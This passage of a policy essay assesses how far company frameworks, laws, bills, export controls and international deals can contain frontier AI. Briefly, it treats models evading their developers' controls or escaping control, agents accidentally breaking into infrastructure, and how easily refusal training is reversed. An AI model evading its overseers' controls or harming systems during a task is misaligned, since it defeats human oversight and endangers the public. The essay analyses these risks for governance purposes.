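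One decent reply is that rigid rules can be bad. Anthropic wrote its first autonomy tasks as placeholders, and it would have been silly to halt a company because a model could write a simple worm, if the model was otherwise harmless. The other is that a promise can have lasting effects even after the company that made it has changed its mind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, credits company frameworks with serving as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

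Companies did hold back in 2026. OpenAI gave up a planned release, and Anthropic delayed a training run that it could have started. These decisions are evidence against the view that competition will always prevent such restraint.

I would not put much weight on them, though, as evidence about the rules. 

Both delays did the companies little harm. OpenAI had another model out by November, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after its announcement. Neither company has yet had to choose between following its rules and staying at the front of the industry. It is also unclear whether a written framework required either decision, so the delays may reflect the judgement of executives more than the rules, and executives can change their minds or lose their jobs.

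On the four-part test, the frameworks do well on measures and fairly well on triggers, although Anthropic's current trigger depends partly on guesses about its competitors. Embedded evaluators partly fill the role of independent checker, which was missing almost everywhere a year earlier. No company has set a consequence for breaking its rules that anyone else could impose. A promise to stop training is a measure, and the company's own rules set no penalty for breaking it.

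The 14-day wait comes closest to passing. It has a clear starting point, the end of training, and a clear measure, keeping the new model out of capabilities research. METR's staff could probably check it from records of which models Anthropic's researchers used. But Amodei introduced it as an experiment, and on 2 December 2026 Anthropic still listed July's version 3.4 as its current policy, so the wait was not yet among its written rules. Now that Anthropic is a public company, shareholders might be able to sue if it lied about keeping to the wait, but they would have no such case if it announced that the experiment was over.

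## Has any government made containment a legal requirement?

Companies are mostly left to enforce their own safety rules, whereas a government can fine a company or take its product off the market. In 2023, Axios described Suleyman as on a mission to persuade Washington and Silicon Valley that governments should license powerful AI. In his essay the next year, he described licensing as an essential part of containment.

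Unlike most other rules, a licence puts the burden of proof on the developer, who may not act until a regulator approves. If the regulator has only a power to stop, the developer may act until the regulator intervenes. The difference matters most when the evidence is thin or the regulator is slow, because a model can then be released under a power to stop but not under a licence. Suleyman's later condition, that a company must prove a system safe before continuing with it, needs a licence.

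By December 2026, the European Union, Britain and the United States had no licensing laws for frontier models. The EU can order a model off the market, and the US government had blocked one without a law written for that purpose.

### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act goes furthest in the West toward requiring containment. Suleyman wrote in 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, that regulation of this kind would almost certainly leave gaps, though it did "hint at a world where containment is on the map".

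The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that number, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, partly by attacking it, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Most large developers signed a code of practice, though Meta refused. The code lists four dangers to look for: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

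These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission can now test a model itself or have independent experts do it. It can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

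The Act mainly governs models that companies put on the market, though. It exempts research and development before that point, and it generally does not cover models that a company uses only internally. In the earlier example, where a model breaks into another firm in March and goes on sale in September, the Commission could do very little before September.

Regulators can sometimes use general laws to restrict a leading AI company. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The authority's concern was privacy rather than containment.

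China has something closer to a licence. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The assessors look largely at political content. The rules exempt systems that are not offered to the public, so they don't stop a company whose chatbot is refused from testing a much more dangerous model in private.

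### The American states and Britain

California nearly enacted the containment condition itself. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to have a full shutdown capability in place before they began training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it singled out models by size and cost regardless of how they were used.

SB 53, which he signed a year later, is much milder. Its strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law doesn't give anyone the power to block a model, but the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

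California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which would otherwise carry no penalty. Microsoft, for example, promises in its framework to pause when it cannot control a risk, so California could fine it for carrying on. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The fine is also small, at most $1 million per violation, while the EU could fine a company with $20 billion in revenue up to $600 million.

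New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315.

Britain has no comparable law. Its government promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, but in December 2026 the AI Security Institute still tested them only by agreement with the companies.

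| | Can an authority stop training? | Internal use? | Public release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | No | Generally not | Yes, by restricting or withdrawing the model |
| China | Not under these rules | Not under these rules | Yes, for services offered to the public |
| California | No | No, but it receives reports on the risks | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | No | No | No |
| Britain | No | No | No |

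The table leaves out the American federal government, which has no frontier AI law to put in it.

### How Washington stopped a model without a law

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets federal agencies examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Companies take part voluntarily. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) pointed out that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

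Within about two weeks, the government had blocked a model release anyway. Officials were worried about how good Anthropic's models had become at finding flaws in software. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that the administration barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic took both models offline days after unveiling them. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of companies that defend networks and infrastructure. The same day, OpenAI said that only customers approved by the administration could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it did not want this to become "the long-term default".

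In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the White House was now dictating who could use new models. A White House official replied that the White House did not give approvals, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). That denial is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI had said three weeks earlier.

This is the most forceful act of containment covered here, and in a sense it is what Suleyman asked for, since someone in authority said no and a finished model went offline. But it is a poor substitute for a rule. The government had published no standard for Anthropic to test its models against beforehand, so the company could not know what would get them banned or unbanned. An official with that much discretion can also be lenient with a favoured company. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under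 fire* (Combs, 2026) reported that critics objected almost at once.

The administration then returned to persuasion. In September it issued another executive order along with an accord on superintelligence, and the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On 3 December officials and company leaders agreed on the accord's first deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Microsoft is not among the six. The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*), so a company that misses a deadline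 breaks no law.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that were under consideration in December. Each bill would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest and the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the first version in July. It grew out of a June draft that would license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, rather than the models themselves. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends private auditors on the grounds that adequate tests do not exist yet and somebody has to invent them quickly. Under the bill the article describes, a state or federal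 attorney general could ask a court to block a model that an auditor found too dangerous. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Trahan's office, sensibly argues for involving the states in enforcement so that the federal government is not "a single point of failure". Trahan's revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It is the only one of the three bills with a true licence, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, though not at any earlier stage. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

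The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would regulate models earlier in their development. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could enforce limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is such an input, so CAISI could apparently forbid a training run before it started. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to other people. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also lists civil penalties.

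The bill's main defect is delay. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other provisions wouldn't take effect until 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI might be fully capable of improving itself in 2027.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence rather than license it. Their September bill would make the ban permanent and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The ban's reach depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. The magazine Reason reported in November that the ban also covers systems with listed "precursor" traits, and argued that this would criminalise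 AI that people use today. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

None of these bills has become law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus and a president opposed to regulation. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. The sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills, though in a Congress with Democrats in control of both houses.

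Still, the federal bills' approach to state laws changed quickly. In June, DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that FRONTIER's forerunner could override three state laws on frontier developers. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that a Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws. By December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws.

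### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic has made three requests of Congress in six months, and they don't fit together very well.

In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) likens the plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's work, which is also Suleyman's favourite regulatory model. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that evaluators would have no financial ties to the developer, and that a system would rate and assign them to stop companies shopping around for a lenient one.

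In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk, and the developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

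Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, lists the bill's weaknesses:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete on "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".
- To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no deference to its judgement or to the evaluators'.
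- The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. The bill does not tell it to consider the harm of *not* blocking it.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the June proposals, but the safeguard against shopping for evaluators seems to have disappeared on the way.

Requiring a court order is easier to defend than Hashim allows. After what happened in June, Anthropic had good reason to want the White House to need a judge's approval, and judges can issue emergency orders within days. The word "imminent" worries me more. If the evidence suggested a 5% chance that a model would escape its developer's control some time next year, that would be alarming, but a government lawyer would struggle to call it imminent. Suleyman wants the company to prove that a system is safe, but this bill would put the burden of proving danger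 on the government.

Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on security and on containment failures. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

Amodei published a third set of requests on 30 November. He wants a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development. The law would let the government block risky training, a power that no American law in force provides. The speed limit would make a company wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself.

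A legal wait would be as easy to check as Anthropic's own, and it would bind competitors too, so companies could no longer use competition as an excuse for not waiting. Somebody would still have to define "much stronger", or companies would release many small improvements and never wait. The gain is also limited, since Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so on his view the outline is far too weak.

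### How the laws and bills do on the four-part test

| Rule | Trigger | Measure | Independent checker | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Marketing a model trained with over 10^25 operations | Testing, reducing risks, security, incident reports | The European Commission | Fines up to 3% of turnover; withdrawal of the model |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Publishing a framework and following it | None in advance; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
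| The June 2026 directive | Never published | Barring foreign nationals | The federal government | The models went offline |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Releasing an advanced model | Getting approval first | Independent verification organisations | No release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Using or releasing a frontier model | Meeting government standards | Government evaluators | A blocked release; civil penalties |
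| Anthropic's October draft | An imminent risk above the thresholds | A court order against the model | Evaluators whom the developer may pay | The court blocks the model |

The EU AI Act is the first rule about frontier AI in this account that somebody must follow and somebody else can verify. But it does not say how much risk is too much. A developer proposes its own limit, and the Commission, whose enforcement powers were four months old in December 2026, has to decide whether to accept it. The Act also meets both conditions only for models on the market. No rule in force meets them for training and internal use, where Suleyman's "we should not build it" would have to apply.

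As written, MONITOR and SAFE would meet the test, and SAFE would cover internal use. The June directive fails the test because of its trigger, even though it was the only measure in the table that had stopped an American frontier model.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture occurs when regulated companies steer their regulator for their own benefit.

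There is a serious argument behind the phrase. Compliance costs are largely fixed, so they hurt small companies more. If a licence costs $10 million a year in testing and paperwork, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but half for a start-up that takes in $20 million. The big company's lawyers will also help write the rules, and the company may come to favour strict licensing around the time it has something to protect. Suleyman's 2023 offer to welcome government involvement once models were far larger fits that pattern.

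One answer is to exempt small companies. SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, for whom that $10 million would be at most 2% of revenue. The first FRONTIER Act varied duties by developer size, and one sponsor said it covered only "the handful of companies" at the frontier, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

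Many people with nothing to sell also want these rules, so it would be odd to describe their support as a favour to Anthropic. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allies including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies". They wanted mandatory, independent audits because they did not trust companies to write their own rules.

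The leaked bill suggests that Sacks was worried about the wrong kind of regulatory capture. An established company can gain from rules that are too hard for its rivals or too easy on itself, and Anthropic's draft looks much more like the second kind. Weak auditors and a government that has to win in court protect companies already releasing powerful models, but do not keep start-ups out. Sacks presumably would not favor the remedy, which is a stricter law that companies have less part in writing.

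Developers of open-weight models have a stronger version of the complaint. A licence might require a company to monitor how people use its model and to withdraw it if something goes wrong. Unlike a company that sells access through its own servers, one that publishes the weights can do neither, however small or careful it is, so for that company the licence amounts to a ban. If most open developers then gave up, a few large firms would control the most capable AI.

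A threshold based on danger would address this, but an exemption for small firms would not, because a firm's size doesn't determine how dangerous its model is. Regulators could require that a model be recallable if it gives real help to someone making a pathogen, and leave the great majority of models alone. They would need reliable ways to measure danger, and the Institute for Security and Technology lists measurement methods and thresholds among the things policymakers have yet to develop.

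## Can containment hold across borders and for downloadable models?

A government can order a company to withdraw a model within its borders, but the model stays available elsewhere, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Most regulation is still useful when it stops at the border. A country that bans a pesticide gets cleaner rivers even if its neighbour does not ban it. But if one country lets a company publish a model that can help someone make a pathogen, every country is at risk.

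In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *The AI Power Paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) designed an international system around this difficulty. Ian Bremmer is a political scientist who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group. They argue that every country that cuts its emissions helps a little with climate change, but AI safety is only as good as the worst-governed country or company, because a single "breakout" model could do enormous damage anywhere. AI governance therefore "can have no gaps". On this view, a company that keeps perfect control of its own model achieves very little if anyone can download a rival's equivalent.

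### The plan Suleyman wrote with Bremmer

Bremmer and Suleyman call their approach "technoprudentialism", after the rules that are supposed to stop one bank's failure from bringing down the financial system. They want at least three new institutions:

- a scientific panel, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to advise governments on what AI can do and how dangerous it is;
- an arms-control arrangement between the United States and China, which a third party might police by monitoring chips and data centres;
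- a Geotechnology Stability Board to deal with emergencies, with the power to take down an extremely dangerous model or tell national authorities to do so.

AI companies would sign the agreements alongside states, since governments "neither understand nor control AI". Developers would have to prove that a system was safe above some reasonable threshold. This is an early version of the condition Suleyman put on superintelligence two years later, although he and Bremmer did not specify when developers had to provide the proof. Bremmer writes in his own summary, GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late*, that he worries most about people misusing powerful and widely available tools. This helps explain why so much of the plan concerns the spread of AI.

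The board is the most original part and also the weakest. It is modeled on the Financial Stability Board, where finance ministries and central banks coordinate their rules, but whose decisions are not legally binding. A similar board could not order a website in an unwilling country to delete a file. Even if it could, people who had already saved the file would still have it. In *The AI Power Paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman want leaving the system to be "costly enough to deter noncompliance", but they do not specify the consequences or who would impose them.

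Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, writes that people have paid little attention to the proposal. That is fair for the second and third institutions but a bit overstated for the first, because the UN General Assembly set up an international scientific panel on AI in 2025.

### Chips as a choke point

Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, which very few companies can make. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) names the chip designer Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as companies whose fortunes have soared with AI. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about DeepMind, discussed these choke points in *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, a Council on Foreign Relations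 interview recorded in June 2026. He thinks ASML reluctantly joined the American controls on China because it depends too heavily on the American market to refuse.

The United States has tightened and then loosened its limits on AI chip sales to China. From 2022, the government normally refused to license sales of the best chips. In January 2026 it began to consider licenses case by case for chips around the level of Nvidia's H200, which is good but no longer the best, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, pressed his staff to approve these sales faster. But Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips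 still weren't reaching China in mid-September.

In November the US government tightened the rules again. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, which gave them the computing power without the chips entering China. A supplier now needs a licence for any data centre worldwide that exceeds a set threshold of computing power and serves companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports.

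The limit works out at roughly 760 H200s, which at a typical 40% efficiency would take about a year to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. That makes it fairly strict on paper. The limit took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), but data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, so it is too early to know whether it works.

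### Do the controls slow anyone?

Export controls on advanced chips probably do constrain Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Evasion also suggests that the controls have an effect, since few people would smuggle chips they could easily buy. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and says some of those chips may have gone to China.

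But nobody has a good estimate of how much the controls have slowed China. In June 2026, nearly four years after they began, Mallaby estimated that China was about eight months behind the American frontier. Without the controls, the gap might have been smaller, or Chinese companies might have been slightly ahead. The gap might also have been much the same, since American companies had more money and an earlier start.

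There is a deeper problem with relying on chips, which is that each year people need fewer of them to reach the same result. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year. If a capability costs $100 million to train today and chip prices stay constant, its cost after *t* years is $100 million ÷ 6^*t*:

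| Years from now | Cost of training the same capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million |
| 1 | $16.7 million |
| 2 | $2.8 million |
| 3 | $463,000 |
| 4 | $77,000 |

At first only a large company or a state can afford the training, but after two years a medium-sized business can, and after four it costs about as much as an expensive car. These figures leave out staff and data, and they assume that the people doing the training know about the better algorithms, which the leading companies increasingly keep secret. But chips also get cheaper, which would make the real cost fall faster. The last row is not very reliable, but even threefold progress a year would reduce the cost to about $1.2 million after four years.

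The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the delay from export controls. If they make computing ten times as expensive for a Chinese company, then with sixfold annual progress the company can afford any given capability about 15 months later than it otherwise would, because 6^1.29 is about 10. That delay could be very useful, but the controls would have to make computing 100 times as expensive to double it.

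The controls can still keep a rival country behind for a long time, because American companies also benefit from better algorithms and continue to have more chips. They are much worse at preventing a particular dangerous capability from being developed anywhere in the world.

Mallaby makes a similar distinction and thinks Washington has its priorities backwards. He compares the contest between America and China to the nuclear standoff, in which each side's weapons discouraged the other from using its own, so he is not very worried about China catching up a little. He worries much more about criminals and terrorists, and would therefore let China have somewhat more chips in return for a joint agreement to stop dangerous models from spreading. This trade is sensible if China keeps to the agreement. The nuclear comparison is less convincing, because a country can use AI for espionage or sabotage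 every day without starting the kind of war that parity is supposed to prevent.

### Models that anyone can download

Once someone has trained a model, chips are an even weaker barrier, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Bremmer and Suleyman conceded this in 2023 and predicted that open versions of leading models would probably appear two or three years after the originals.

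The gap turned out to be shorter. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. Mallaby's estimate of eight months is longer, though it compares countries, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. The gap also depends on the task. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) that Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released in December 2026, passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%. Ergo cost a tenth as much to use. Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, led other open-weight models on one independent index that month.

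Defenders can use even a gap of several months. If a new closed model is good at finding flaws in software, its developer can give it to the people who maintain that software before criminals get an equivalent for free. The gap helps much less with biology, because defenders can't patch human immune systems in eight months the way they can patch software.

Mallaby gives equal weight to two objections to open-weight models: people can easily re-engineer them for uses their makers never intended, and the models have no kill switch. To show why a kill switch matters, he describes a cyberattack in Mexico in which the attackers used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Both companies cut off the attackers' access, which he says ended the attack. If the attackers had been running an open-weight model on their own computers, no company could have cut off their access.

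Developers can instead try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model before they publish it. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026. It removed cyberattack material from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the score still rose by 48 points, and the filtering prevented only about a sixth of the increase that would have occurred without it.

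Moonshot deserves some credit for weakening one of its product's abilities for the sake of safety when no known law required it. But the result suggests that hacking skill is hard to remove. A model that understands software well can work out a lot about how to break it, and a coding model that did not understand software would be hard for Moonshot to sell.

Filtering may work better for biology, where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after the researchers trained them on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, and they did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. Filtering is therefore much harder to undo than training a finished model to refuse, which people can usually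 reverse easily. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, and a determined group with more data and money could probably teach it the missing knowledge.

### Copying a model without stealing it

Even if a company keeps its model's weights secret, others can use distillation to copy much of what makes the model valuable. They send the model a large number of questions and train a weaker model on the answers. Collecting the answers can be cheap. At $10 per million tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $20,000.

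In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though the terms of service of OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use by competitors. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

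If the American official is right, American companies are giving away their lead through their own products, and they could slow Chinese companies a great deal by screening customers and looking for accounts that ask suspiciously systematic questions. If the other account is right, screening would achieve less, because Chinese developers would keep improving their own methods. Either way, the security standards in the companies' frameworks address only part of the problem, because they protect the file that holds the weights, while distillation copies the model's abilities from its answers. Developers can make distillation harder, but they cannot prevent it entirely without withholding useful answers from customers.

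### What governments have promised one another

Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023. At the first, at Bletchley Park in Britain, 28 countries including the United States and China agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but did not agree on what to do about it. The 2024 Seoul summit produced the most practical result, voluntary commitments from sixteen companies that led to Microsoft's framework and others like it. In Paris in 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. The 2026 New Delhi statement was also voluntary.

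Three initiatives followed within a month in late 2026. Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promise shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", so a company that never considers testing appropriate can skip it without breaking its promise. The Next Web noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

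Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, in his office's statement *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will pursue it through its 2027 G20 presidency. The G20 is a better place to start than the Paris Call because both the United States and China belong to it, but countries that disagree this much could easily agree on a text that requires nothing.

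The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have also been talking. At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that a formal dialogue would meet by November. Then, in Shenzhen, the two countries agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the American treasury secretary (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

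A channel for discussing incidents is modest but worth having. If one country's AI agent accidentally breaks into the other's power grid, someone needs to be able to explain this quickly and have a chance of being believed. But none of these agreements limits what either country may build or publish.

### Deterrence instead of treaties

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose limiting dangerous AI projects in a way that needs much less agreement. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The proposal starts from the fear that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence could dominate or destroy its rivals. To prevent this, rivals would spy on the project and then sabotage it, first with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres.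 Because every state knows this, the threat should deter reckless bids for dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

This kind of deterrence cannot stop a terrorist with a laptop, so the plan also includes non-proliferation. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track uranium, and companies would protect their model weights from theft.

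MAIM is attractive because it includes a consequence, which almost every other international proposal lacks, and it doesn't require states to trust each other or sign anything. But it works only if spies can tell when a project has become dangerous. A company's most important advance could be a better algorithm, which wouldn't change how its data centre looks. A state that misjudges the danger could bomb the infrastructure of a rival, perhaps a nuclear-armed one, by mistake, or attack too late to stop the project.

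MAIM also gets harder to apply as training needs less computing. There are few enough giant data centres today for a foreign intelligence service to watch. If the same capability needs a thirty-sixth of the computing two years later, a state can hide the project or run it in several places at once. The plan is quite a plausible description of how frightened governments might behave, but it is a bad substitute for inspections as a way to keep the world safe. It may be most useful for persuading governments that they would prefer inspections.

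### Applying the four-part test abroad

| Rule or plan | Trigger | Measure | Independent checker | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American chip rule, November 2026 | Serving Chinese companies from a data centre above the threshold, or shipping chips to five listed countries | Getting a licence | The Commerce Department | Penalties under export law |
| Geotechnology Stability Board (proposed) | Somebody uploads an extremely dangerous model | Taking it down | The board | None named |
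| Paris Call | An incident, or a model for which testing is "appropriate" | Alerts; outside testing | Outside testers, if used | None |
| US–China incident channel | An AI-related incident | Contacting the other government | None | None |
| Manchester Compact and UN framework | Not yet written | Not yet written | Promised in both | Not yet written |
| MAIM | A rival's bid for dominance | Holding back | The rival's spies | Sabotage |

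Only the chip rule passes. But it depends on who is using the chips rather than how dangerous the resulting model is, so a careless American company can use as many as it can afford.

Mallaby's proposed bargain could pass too, if the two governments defined its terms properly. The trigger would be a model that reaches an agreed level of skill at, say, making biological weapons. The measure would be to keep its weights private, and the consequence of publishing them would be losing access to chips. This rule would be much easier to verify than arms-control agreements usually are, because publishing a model is a public act. Inspectors would still need to test models before release, and somebody could leak the weights anonymously, as happened to Meta's first Llama model in 2023.

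### Surveillance and concentrated power

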